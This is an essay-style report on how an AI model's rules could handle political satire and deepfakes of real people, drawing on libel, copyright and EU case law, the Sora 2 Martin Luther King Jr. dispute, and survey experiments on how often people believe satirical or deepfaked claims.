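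In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual-property right in a person's voice and likeness. The 2025 version exempted satire, parody, news, commentary and criticism. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 bill on June 18 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), and it was heading for the full Senate in July (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Some senators still had First Amendment concerns about the bill, which they expected to settle before a floor vote (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*).

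The Danish and American bills both rely on platforms removing material after a complaint, and a platform with thousands of complaints has little reason to check whether each item is satire. An exception for satire may therefore help only the satirists who contest a removal. A company writing a rule for its model can do better by applying the exception before anyone complains.

### Satire of politicians at the European Court of Human Rights

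The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments across Europe, has protected some very rude satire. In 1998 the Vienna Secession, an artists' association, exhibited a painting by Otto Mühl of 34 public figures, including Mother Teresa, naked and engaged in sexual acts. Mühl had painted the bodies and pasted on heads from newspaper photographs, with black bars over the eyes. Walter Meischberger, a former politician of the right-wing Freedom Party, persuaded the Austrian courts to ban further exhibition of the painting.

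In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European judges ruled four to three that the ban violated freedom of expression. They described satire as art and social commentary that exaggerates and distorts reality and "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". The painting plainly didn't record anything Meischberger had done, and the majority thought it addressed his public standing as a politician rather than his private life. Some of the dissenters thought the painting violated his dignity. The vote was too close for the case to serve as a general licence for sexual images of politicians.

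*Eon v. France* (2013) concerned a milder insult. When President Nicolas Sarkozy visited Laval in 2008, Hervé Eon waved a small placard reading "Casse toi pov'con", roughly "get lost, you jerk". Sarkozy had said the same words to a man who refused to shake his hand at an agricultural show. The French courts convicted Eon of insulting the president and fined him €30, suspended. The European judges still found a violation of his freedom of expression, partly because criminal penalties for such conduct could discourage satire on public questions.

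Neither judgment obliges a private company to draw anything, but both give some idea of what satire a cautious rule would block. A model told to avoid insulting heads of state would have refused to produce Eon's placard, whose whole joke was that it repeated the president's own words.

### A school-board candidate, a governor's child and a stranger on a stadium screen

Suppose a user wants a cartoon of Tom Reyes, who is running for a school board and has promised to remove half the books from the library. American law treats candidates much like officials, so his campaign is open to ridicule. But the model has probably never heard of him, so it can't tell whether he is a candidate or the user's former boyfriend. If it asked, the user could easily make up an answer.

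A sensible approach is for the model to make jokes that would do little harm if the user were lying. It can show Reyes guarding a row of empty shelves, but it shouldn't write a song about his drinking, because the user's word is the only evidence that he drinks. Realistic fakes of Reyes also deserve at least as much caution as fakes of Alder, because reporters are less likely to check them.

Alder's twelve-year-old son doesn't gain a public role because his mother holds office. Comedians mostly respect this. In January 2017 NBC suspended Katie Rich, a writer for Saturday Night Live, over a tweet about Donald Trump's ten-year-old son. Satirists lose little by leaving a child out, since a joke about Alder closing public schools while paying for a private one can show her alone at the school gate. Adult children are different if they take a public job or public money. If Alder's grown-up daughter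 won the paving contract, it would be fair to satirize her over that contract.

People who become famous by accident are harder cases, because by the time a user asks for a joke about them, everybody seems to be making it. But popular curiosity doesn't make someone a public figure. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), which concerned a magazine's report of a wealthy couple's divorce, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to equate a "public controversy" with anything that interests the public. Three years later, in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, it held that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making their target famous. So the fact that many memes about a person already exist is a weak argument for generating another.

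In July 2025, the stadium screen at a Coldplay concert showed a technology executive and a colleague embracing, and they ducked. A fake apology in the executive's name that quoted a Coldplay lyric then spread so widely as real that his company had to deny it. A model could draw an anonymous couple ducking out of a camera's view, which keeps most of the joke. It shouldn't write an apology in the executive's name or depict his colleague in new scenes, because neither of them had asked the public for anything.

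### Martin Luther King Jr. and control by the family

Leaders may still need protection after they die, even though the dead can't sue for libel in the United States. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in September 2025, it restricted videos of living public figures but allowed videos of historical ones. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop.

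On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but said public figures and their families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used". It also let representatives of other dead people ask for the same treatment.

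There is a decent case for this principle. King can't answer the videos, his children have to watch them, and a lifelike moving figure is more distressing than a drawing. The law also gives heirs some support. In 1982, in a case about a company selling plastic busts of King, Georgia's supreme court recognised a right of publicity that continues after death.

But the bust case was about merchandise. California's law on dead celebrities, as quoted in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.*, exempted works of "political or newsworthy value" from the need for permission, and satire of a dead leader usually has some of both. Families also have interests of their own. In 2018 King's estate licensed one of his sermons for a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks, although King had warned in that same sermon about advertisers who talk people into buying cars. A satirist might want to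 show King walking off the set of the commercial. Under OpenAI's principle, the estate that licensed the sermon could block that satire.

The principle seems even worse when applied to tyrants. Stalin's grandson Yevgeny Dzhugashvili sued a Russian newspaper over an article that blamed Stalin for mass killings. He lost in Russia, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2014. A company that let families control a likeness would have given him, on request, the control over Stalin's depiction that the courts had denied him. OpenAI could refuse such a request, but it would then be judging which families deserve control, and the principle alone would no longer decide the matter.

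A ban on racist degradation would have stopped the monkey-noise video without involving the estate, and would protect dead people whose families have no lawyer. The deception rule would cover a grainy clip of King endorsing a present-day candidate. Families could keep control over advertisements, and perhaps over lifelike video for some years after a death, when grief is the main concern. They shouldn't be able to veto recognisable satire, in any medium, of what a leader did in public.

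### Limits that don't depend on the class

Sexual depictions need a rule without exceptions, because they humiliate the person whether or not anybody believes them. Lawmakers have also moved toward strict rules. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid notice. In June 2026, the European Parliament backed a ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes, Kammer reported in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). The ban is due to start on December 2, according to Wolters Kluwer.

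A model that follows the flat rule would refuse to make Mühl's painting, but that loss is worth accepting. Mühl made one canvas, with crude bodies and bars over the eyes, whereas a model could produce explicit pictures of every woman in a legislature within hours, and a user could ask for each version to look a little more like a photograph. Satirists would still have plenty of ways to embarrass a politician. For example, the rule allows a picture of Alder wearing only a barrel, the old cartoonist's sign for bankruptcy.

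| Who is depicted | What users may mock | What the model should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or candidate | Conduct in office, policies, campaign, fitness for the job | Unsupported claims about private life, especially for little-known candidates |
| All-purpose public figure | Public conduct and public image | Private matters with no bearing on either |
| Limited-purpose public figure | Their part in the controversy | The rest of their life |
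| Politician's young child | The parent's conduct | The child's name and likeness |
| Private person in a viral event | The event, using an anonymous figure | The person's name and likeness |
| Dead leader | Public life and legacy | Fake archive material; advertising without the heirs' consent |
| Everyone above | Only what their own row allows | Sexual depictions, threats, degradation based on race or religion, deceptive depictions |

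## Asking whether a reasonable viewer would take it as fact

A ban on deceptive depictions of real people, whether public figures or private individuals, only works if a model can recognise a deceptive depiction. American judges have dealt with nearly the same problem for decades, because someone who sues for libel over a joke has to show that it stated or implied a fact. Most of those jokes appeared in magazines and newspapers, though, and some of the judges' reasoning applies only to print.

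### A fake liquor ad and a charge of perjury

In November 1983 Hustler magazine printed a fake ad for Campari, the Italian liqueur. In Campari's real ads, celebrities talked about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. In Hustler's version, the minister Jerry Falwell described a drunken first time with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom said "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the page as fiction.

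Falwell sued for libel and emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because it found that readers couldn't reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts about him or events he took part in, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that award. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for emotional distress over a piece like this unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell's side had argued that the ad was too outrageous to count as an ordinary political caricature. The justices agreed that it compared poorly with the great political cartoons, but thought a test of outrageousness would let jurors punish whatever they disliked.

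So disgust, like hostility, is a poor indicator that a depiction is deceptive, although a model with a rule against all sexual depictions would still refuse to produce Hustler's ad.

The jury's question came from *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), in which a real Miss Wyoming sued over a magazine story about a fictional Miss Wyoming whose sexual talents made her coach levitate. The appeals court ruled for the magazine because no reader could have believed the story. It also said that the test is how readers could reasonably understand a story, so labeling it "fiction" or "humor" doesn't settle the matter.

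Calling a statement opinion doesn't by itself protect it either. After a brawl at a high-school wrestling match in Ohio, a newspaper columnist wrote that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath at a hearing about it. The newspaper defended the column as opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court asked whether the column implied something that could be proved true or false. An accusation of perjury can be, so Milkovich could continue his suit. But the Court kept the protection for exaggeration and insults that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts. In an earlier case, people at a town's council meetings had called a developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and even a careless reader would have known that they weren't accusing him of a crime.

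*Milkovich* is relevant to cartoons too. Suppose a user wants Alder drawn with banknotes spilling from her handbag. Nobody would take the drawing as a record of a real scene, but some readers might conclude that she takes bribes. I still expect most readers would see a general complaint about money in politics, which cartoonists have been making with bags of cash for well over a century. The risk grows if the user wants the bag labelled with a contractor's name, a date and a sum. The model then has to consider the accusation as well as the scene, and the silliness of the drawing doesn't contradict the accusation.

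### A six-year-old in ankle shackles

In 1999 Darlene Whitten, a judge in Denton County, Texas, ordered the detention of Christopher Beamon, a thirteen-year-old who had written a Halloween story about shooting a teacher and two classmates. The story was a school assignment, and he had received a grade of 100, plus extra credit for reading it aloud. He spent five days in a juvenile facility. The district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, declined to prosecute.

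The Dallas Observer, an alternative weekly, responded with a fake news story headed "Stop the madness", about the arrest of six-year-old Cindy Bradley for a book report on Maurice Sendak's *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the story, officials put her in ankle shackles after reviewing a disciplinary record that included sitting on her feet. The fictional Isaacks said he had considered trying her as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits". The story also included a religious group named the God Fearing Opponents of Freedom, or GOOF.

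Whitten and Isaacks sued for libel, and two Texas courts refused to dismiss the case. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, the appeals judges noted that the piece ran under the heading "News", gave officials believable quotes and had convinced several readers it was true.

The Supreme Court of Texas disagreed in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004). It adopted the *Pring* test and thought the lower court had underestimated the reasonable reader, who is "no dullard" and can tell satire from sincerity. The officials had complained that many people judge an article after a few paragraphs, but the court said the reasonable reader reads the whole article, and it would not hold a newspaper liable for what other people concluded. It also declined to count how many real readers had believed the story, because some people always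 take satire as fact. For example, a Beijing newspaper had recently reprinted, as fact, a story from the satirical newspaper The Onion in which Congress threatened to leave Washington unless it got a Capitol with a retractable roof.

The court listed seven clues, including the shackles, the acronym GOOF and a six-year-old's comments on Salinger and Twain. All seven are in the article, its headline or its photograph, so a copy of the page would include them. The judges also gave weight to the Observer's irreverent tone, its earlier satires and the publicity around Beamon, which a copy might not convey. They treated a disclaimer as one more signal, helpful but not decisive.

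The Observer's staff had planted the clues on purpose. Julie Lyons, the editor-in-chief, had asked for a draft that was funnier and more obviously satire, and she said they chose a six-year-old because the authorities can't detain a child that young. Their choice of age is probably the most useful part of the case for model designers. Real officials had already jailed a thirteen-year-old over a story, so the satire was uncomfortably close to the news, and the writers made the central event impossible instead of adding a joke to a minor detail.

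The case also shows a weakness in the test. Several judges read the same page and disagreed about how a reasonable person would understand it, and two careful people reviewing a model's output will sometimes disagree in the same way.

### The book that Esquire pretended to recall

On May 18, 2011, an Esquire magazine blog published a satirical story claiming that the publisher Joseph Farah was pulping all 200,000 copies of a book released the day before. The book, by Jerome Corsi, argued that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Obama had published his full birth certificate three weeks earlier, and the story claimed this had persuaded Farah that the book contained errors. Farah actually stood by the book. About ninety minutes after publishing the story, Esquire added an update saying it was satire. Farah and Corsi said that customers had asked for refunds and shops had taken the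 book off their shelves, and they sued for more than $100 million.

They lost in *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, asked whether a reasonable reader could have taken the story as fact after time to reflect, and concluded that one could not. Readers of a politics blog would have known about the birth-certificate dispute and about Esquire's habit of running pieces like "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld". The story also quoted an anonymous source who swore a lot, and credited Corsi with an invented book about a faked moon landing. Above all, the judges found it "inconceivable" that Farah would change his mind so suddenly, given how often he had said the opposite.

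A model shouldn't copy that last argument. By the same logic, nobody could reasonably believe a fake announcement that a candidate had quit, because every serious candidate has spent months promising to win. But candidates do quit unexpectedly, and reporters rush to cover it, so "She would never do that" is a poor sign of satire. Assuming that viewers will reflect is also less safe on the morning of an election, when some will vote before they have done so.

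The judges may still have been right to rule for Esquire. A magazine that faces a nine-figure claim over a misunderstood joke might stop publishing satire, and Esquire had corrected the confusion quickly. A model can prevent such confusion more easily, by changing the draft before anyone sees it. For example, it could have Farah announce that he will recycle the pulped books into 200,000 birth certificates. That makes the same point about the book and would probably leave fewer booksellers unsure what to do with their copies.

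### The fake police page and The Onion's brief

In 2016, Anthony Novak made a Facebook page with the name and profile picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio. His posts advertised free abortions in a police van and a recruitment drive that urged minorities not to apply. The page lasted about twelve hours and prompted eleven calls to the police, totaling twelve minutes. Officers arrested Novak under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail and sued after a jury acquitted him.

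The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, sounded sympathetic in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2019). It said that the law judges parody by the standard of a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook", and that a parody needn't announce itself. But it left a jury to decide whether Novak's page was a parody. No jury ever did, because the same court ended the case in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022) by granting the officers qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The judges did not decide whether the page was parody, though people sometimes cite the decision as a ruling that it wasn't. They also said they doubted that the prosecution had been worthwhile.

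The judges had hesitated because Novak deleted comments pointing out that his page was fake and, when the real department posted a warning about the impostor, copied the warning onto his own page. He said this deepened the satire, but the judges thought an officer could reasonably see it as impersonation. They added in a footnote that a scammer with a misleading copy of a government website couldn't escape the law by mixing in some parody.

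Novak asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in October 2022 The Onion filed a brief supporting him, arguing that parody has to pass for the real thing at first. Parody copies the form of its target so that the reader starts to believe it, and then its absurdity reveals the trick and, ideally, what is ridiculous about the target. A label at the top would remove the moment of belief and most of the comedy. The Onion illustrated this by imitating a solemn legal filing while claiming to have 4.3 trillion daily readers. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

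The Onion's brief is right about form, and requiring every parody to look like one at first glance would ruin the genre. A model can copy a press release, a campaign ad or a police bulletin as exactly as the user likes. But people who quote the brief tend to forget the second half of its argument, that the reader has to find out the text is a parody. The brief lets its own readers find out by claiming that The Onion has four trillion readers, several hundred times the population of the earth. A forged resignation letter also passes for the real thing, but nothing then corrects the reader's false belief.

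The same distinction helps with Novak's page. The posts about the abortion van are absurd in themselves, and a model could write them. A sober notice saying that this is the department's only official page, and that the other one is a fake, makes a separate claim with nothing absurd in it. A model should refuse to write that notice, even if it has just written jokes for the same user.

### Copyright and trademark parody

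Parody also comes up in copyright and trademark cases, which are about who owns a song or a brand. A company that borrowed its definition of satire from those rules would do real harm.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, an exception to copyright that lets people borrow from protected works. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" without the publisher's permission. The justices reasoned that parody has a special claim to borrow because it needs to imitate a work to comment on it. Satire that uses the work to mock something else "can stand on its own two feet", so the satirist needs some other justification for borrowing. The Court didn't rule out fair use for satire, but lower courts have often treated the distinction as important. In 1997 a federal appeals court upheld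 an order blocking a book about the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss, partly because the book mocked the trial and not Dr. Seuss.

That distinction makes some sense for deciding whether an artist should pay for a licence, but as a rule about depicting politicians it would exclude much of the best work. When the cartoonist Walt McDougall drew the presidential candidate James G. Blaine dining with millionaires as "The Royal Feast of Belshazzar", he was attacking Blaine, not the Book of Daniel. "Stop the madness" borrowed from Sendak and quoted him, but its targets were a judge and a prosecutor. The ribbon-cutting cartoon of Alder borrows from no other work. A model that allowed "parody" in *Campbell*'s sense and refused "satire" would reject all three, although none would deceive a reasonable viewer. It might also accept a perfect forgery of an Alder press release if the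 user said the target was her press office's prose style.

Trademark law is about confusion over who made or approved a product, so it doesn't help a model judge whether people will believe that Alder took a bribe. In *Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023), the whiskey company objected to a squeaky dog toy shaped like its bottle, with the name "Bad Spaniels" and a joke about what the dog had left on the carpet. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the toymaker got no special free-speech protection at the outset if it used the borrowed features as its own brand, though the joke still counted when a court decided whether shoppers would be confused. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim by Farah and Corsi against Esquire because the law they relied on covers commercial speech and Esquire was making a political point. The confusion test does have some use when a user wants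 a fake story under a real newspaper's masthead, since readers may believe the story because of who seems to have published it.

European copyright law is more favorable to satirists. In 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a politician from the Flemish far-right party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars with a cover imitating that of an old comic book. The original showed a benefactor scattering coins. Deckmyn's version replaced him with the mayor of Ghent and showed immigrants collecting the money. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The parody doesn't have to mock the work it borrows from, so a comic-book cover aimed at a mayor can qualify. National courts must still balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the copyright owner's interests, which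 include not having the comic associated with a discriminatory message.

The EU also has an exception for pastiche, but its scope was unclear for years. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it on April 14, 2026. As Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* recounted, the dispute was over a 1997 hip-hop track that looped a two-second sample from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" without permission, and the litigation lasted more than two decades. According to the law firm Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), pastiche covers only new works that evoke existing ones, differ noticeably from them and use their characteristic elements in a recognisable creative dialogue. The law professor García Vidal (2026), in *Use as pastiche of another person's work or rendition protected by copyright*, pointed out that the new work needn't be funny.

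The court also decided that the maker's intention doesn't settle whether something is pastiche. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported in *CJEU* that it is enough if a person who knows the borrowed work would recognise the pastiche. A model can likewise ignore the maker's stated intentions, but it needs to consider a different audience. A person who has never heard the Kraftwerk track matters little in a copyright case, but a voter who doesn't know of Governor Alder may well choose her opponent after seeing a fake.

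Suppose an artist redraws the poster for *Jaws*, with Alder as the shark rising out of a pothole towards a small car.

| Area of law | What the court decides | Result for the Alder poster |
|---|---|---|
| US libel | Could a reasonable viewer take it as stating facts about her? | No |
| US copyright, *Campbell* | Does it comment on the film poster it borrows? | Hardly, so the artist needs another justification |
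| US trademark, *Jack Daniel's* | Would buyers be confused about who made or approved it? | Very unlikely |
| EU parody, *Deckmyn* | Does it evoke the poster, differ noticeably and express humour or mockery? | Yes, subject to the balance of interests |
| EU pastiche, *Pelham* | Is it in recognisable creative dialogue with the poster? | Arguable |

Only the libel question is about deception. A company may also have good reasons to worry about the film studio's copyright, but it should cover copyright in a separate rule and tell the user which rule caused a refusal. Otherwise, a satirist whose request is refused over copyright in the shark will think the refusal was meant to protect the governor.

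### The test in a form a model can use

A model can base its procedure on the libel cases. It should look at the whole piece, say in one sentence what a viewer who believed it would think had happened, and then point to something in the piece that shows it didn't happen. If the model can't find anything, it should offer to add something that would show this, and decline to make the piece if the user refuses.

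"The whole piece" means what remains after resharing: the picture and any words drawn into it, the full audio clip, or the full text. It doesn't include the account that posts it or the caption above it. The model should be a little stricter than the Texas court about where a clue appears, because people cut clips and screenshot headlines. GOOF works as a clue in the body of a fake article, but a plausible headline about a real official's arrest needs its own clue.

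Naming the claimed event makes the model state something specific, such as "Alder fell asleep during a budget hearing," that can be compared with the picture. "This is satirical" is too vague to check. Some pieces contain more than one event. In the parody of Alder's radio address, no reasonable listener would believe the part about state parks, but the dull sentence about bridge inspections could pass as fact. It needs a rewrite, perhaps one in which she replaces the inspectors with a suggestion box on each bridge.

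A clue that a depiction is satire has to make the depicted event itself unbelievable. A joke placed beside the event isn't enough, which is why the crayon in the Texas Senate ad didn't show viewers that James Talarico's monologue was invented. Impossible facts work well, as do confessions that no politician would make in those words. But if a video credibly shows a man accepting a bribe, putting a funny hat on him doesn't make the bribe any less believable.

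The user's own word should count for little, and so should several other things that look like evidence. The subject's known opinions are unreliable for the same reason that *Farah* is a risky precedent. Offensiveness has no bearing on whether viewers would believe a depiction, as Falwell's case showed, and neither does the quality of the joke.

The model also has to decide how much its imagined viewer knows. Courts assume a sensible, reasonably well-informed reader, and the model can assume the same when the subject is a national leader. But hardly anyone knows the positions of Tom Reyes, the school-board candidate, so a parody that is funny only to people who know them will look like news to everyone else. For little-known people, the clue that the piece is satire should be clear to a viewer who has never heard of them.

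### Video without a masthead

An obvious objection is that satire was easier to recognize in these cases than it is in a realistic video. Hustler, the Observer and Esquire had reputations, so their readers knew roughly what to expect. Novak, who had no such reputation, went to jail and never got a ruling that his page was parody. All of them worked mainly in text. People read a newspaper story as somebody's account of an event, but they are used to treating a recording as the event itself. A realistic video appears in their feeds between a friend's holiday pictures and a genuine news clip, with nothing around it to suggest a joke.

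Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI?* describes how Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated apparently AI-made pictures in 2023 of Donald Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known doctor during the pandemic. The campaign mixed them with real photos and didn't disclose that they were fake. In another case, the radio host Mark Kaye made a picture of Trump with his arms around a group of Black women at a party and shared it with more than a million Facebook followers, above an article about Black voters supporting Trump. Kaye said that he was a storyteller, not a photojournalist, but nothing in his picture or the campaign's fake ones would have shown viewers that the scenes were invented.

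One reply is that people adapt. The American free-speech group FIRE notes in *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* that a critic in 1858 called the telegraph "too fast for the truth", and that the New-York Tribune had given up on the honesty of photographs by 1897. This is true and a good argument against panic, but it doesn't help much with a fake released the night before a vote. Even if a society learns to distrust recordings over twenty years, a fake can still mislead voters in an election before then. People who learn to distrust fakes may also start to doubt genuine recordings.

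A better reply is that the test can work without considering the publication's reputation. The Texas court treated reputation as one signal among several, and a model can ignore it and still check whether anything in the piece shows that the event didn't happen. Applied that way, the test catches the pictures of Trump with Fauci and with the women at the party, because nothing in them shows that the scenes are made up. It also leaves room for realistic satire. In 2024 a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad used an imitation of her voice, and FIRE argued that the words made the parody clear, since the fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she doesn't know the first thing about running the country. Candidates don't say that about themselves in their own ads. Even if the voice were perfect, a reasonable listener could tell that the ad was a parody, at least if they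 heard the whole ad and not just one sentence from the middle.

The reply does concede that, without the masthead, some satire that won in court would fail a model's test, most likely including Esquire's recall story. The Texas judges quoted a libel scholar who warned against law that "rewards low humor", and a model that always requires a visible absurdity will favor slapstick over dry irony. Libel courts can be generous to irony partly because the alternative is to make a publisher pay damages. Asking for one more ridiculous detail is a smaller burden, though a satirist who has worked hard on a deadpan sentence won't welcome the request.

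A model can leave room for dry satire by requiring fewer clues when a piece looks less like evidence. A drawing or an obviously comic essay can stay quite dry. A fake news article needs a clue that an attentive reader will find, but the clue can come late as long as the headline doesn't make a believable claim by itself. In a lifelike recording of a candidate, the absurdity should be in the words or actions that the viewer would otherwise believe, and it should come early enough that a ten-second cut still contains it.

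## Which jokes people mistake for real

Judges have to imagine how a reasonable viewer would understand a joke, but researchers can show it to a few hundred people and ask them. Their experiments mostly support checking whether the claimed event is plausible, and give weaker support to some other clues. Hardly any of the experiments used video from current AI generators.

### Getting the joke but mistaking its target

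The best-known evidence that people miss satire concerns Stephen Colbert, who played a blustering conservative pundit on the late-night comedy show The Colbert Report. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) reports a study in which 332 American undergraduates watched a three-minute clip of Colbert interviewing the liberal radio host Amy Goodman about the Iraq war. The more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think that Colbert was only pretending to joke and really believed liberals were wrong. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny.

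LaMarre said in WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire* that conservatives understood Colbert was parodying a conservative but thought his real target was liberals. She rejected the common reading of the study as proof that they didn't realise he was doing satire. Once the researchers had accounted for sex, age, party and a few other traits, political views explained only about 6% of the variation in how serious students thought he was. Students disagreed about this even though about 95% of them watched the show at least sometimes.

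The study is less relevant to a rule about deception than its fame suggests. Colbert really interviewed Goodman, so the clip contained no invented event, and the students disagreed only about his opinions. If a user asks for a mock speech praising Governor Alder's potholes, some of her supporters may enjoy it as a sincere tribute. A model needn't prevent that kind of misreading, which is a risk of irony.

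### Believing claims from The Onion and The Babylon Bee

Believing that an invented event happened is a more serious mistake. Over six months in 2019, R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen regularly collected the false political stories that people were sharing most, and asked more than 800 Americans whether they were true. Their list of 120 falsehoods included 23 from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, and nine from The Onion. They reported in Ohio State University's *Too many people think satirical news is real* that at least 15% of Republicans called eight of the Bee's claims "definitely true". Democrats fell for The Onion more often, and almost one in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counselor, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

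Those are the most striking results, and the averages are lower. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, analysed the answers of 480 of the panellists, all of them Democrats or Republicans. On average, 7% called a claim from satire definitely true, compared with 9% for other falsehoods. Some of the 7% didn't sincerely believe the claim. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, about 4% of people called claims the researchers had just made up definitely true, apparently because some respondents endorse anything that helps their party. So perhaps 3% sincerely believed the average satirical claim, though the most successful one convinced about 16%.

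The researchers showed panellists each satirical headline rewritten as a plain statement, without its source or picture. One statement was that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. The survey can therefore help show what happens when somebody repeats a joke as news, but it can't show how many of its own readers The Onion fools.

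One of the most widely believed claims came from a Babylon Bee article with invented quotes from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. About 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats thought it was definitely true that she had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. People presumably believed the quote because it resembled what her opponents already thought of her. A model that checks whether invented words fit a politician's views should therefore also consider what the politician's opponents think those views are.

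### Text, voice and video

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested the common assumption that fake video is far more convincing than fake text, with 5,724 Americans in the fall of 2020. The researchers hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren to perform in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. The impersonator made scandalous remarks that a politician might plausibly make without knowing the microphone is on. The researchers presented these scandals as deepfake video, audio or a text headline, among real stories in an imitation news feed.

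The video, audio and text versions fooled people about equally often. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Respondents who knew more about politics did no better than the rest.

Some respondents saw a skit in which the impersonator kept her own face, as in ordinary television satire. The journalism website Nieman Lab covered an earlier analysis of the same experiment, with slightly different figures. In that analysis, 30% of viewers thought the skit was more likely real than not, compared with 47% for the deepfake video. A visible impersonator clearly helps, but 30% is still a lot. The researchers had written the lines to be plausible, so the skit had the form of satire but no absurd event.

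A smaller experiment in Ireland measured memory and found a difference between media. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Gillian Murphy and her colleagues asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing deepfakes he could with public tools, then tested 443 people. Only 6% "remembered" the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service. A fake story about Simon Harris made people less willing to vote for him, but one about another politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no such effect.

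The two results are compatible, since people can believe a headline without forming a memory of having seen the event. They suggest that a model shouldn't scrutinize a request less just because it is for text. The fake press release announcing Alder's resignation may mislead as many people as a video would, even if people would remember the video longer. Neither experiment tested a still picture on its own, so the evidence is weaker for still pictures, which are one of the most common kinds of request.

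It is weaker still for current video. The Warren deepfakes date from 2020. Another experiment, in the United States and the Netherlands, found that deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* noted that those videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors. Newer generators have removed many such flaws.

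Studies using newer AI-generated video have mostly left out politicians. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney on health, the environment and entertainment. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) asked 87 people to judge 36 clips, half of them real, about film, history and the environment. There appears to be no published experiment that shows people political satire from this year's video generators and asks which events they think happened. More realistic video could make viewers more likely to believe what they see, but familiarity with AI could make them more suspicious. In the Irish experiment, a third of participants picked out a true story as fake.

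### The cues a model can check

The strongest evidence about plausibility comes from a second task, in which Barari and colleagues asked the same respondents to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% spotted a fake Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted a fake Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election. The clips also differed in quality, setting and politician, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap.

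| Cue | Likely effect on belief | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claimed event | Raises it | Fairly strong |
| Words close to the person's known or supposed views | Raises it | Moderate |
| Audio without pictures | Makes little difference compared with video | Fairly strong, but from 2020 |
| Drawn or exaggerated style | Lowers it | Moderate for a visible impersonator, weak for drawings |
| News-like format | Raises it | Weak |
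| Physical impossibility | Lowers it a lot | Weak |

About one viewer in ten failed to spot the fake of Trump's resignation, even though the researchers had asked them to look for fakes, and people scrolling through a feed get no such warning. The result therefore doesn't show that nobody would believe a politician had done something so out of character. Trump was also the most closely watched politician in the country. If Tom Reyes appeared in a video withdrawing from his school-board race, few viewers would wonder why they hadn't already heard about it.

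Physical impossibility is the clue that helps most in the libel cases, but researchers have done little to test it directly. Poulsen and colleagues mention satirical stories in which Joe Biden speaks in tongues and Trump punches a baby, and say that nobody would be expected to believe them, but they didn't test those stories. Researchers study believable fakes because those are the dangerous ones. Still, if people doubt a resignation because it is surprising, they will probably doubt a governor riding a dinosaur, and it would be odd to demand a trial with thousands of participants before relying on physical impossibility as a clue.

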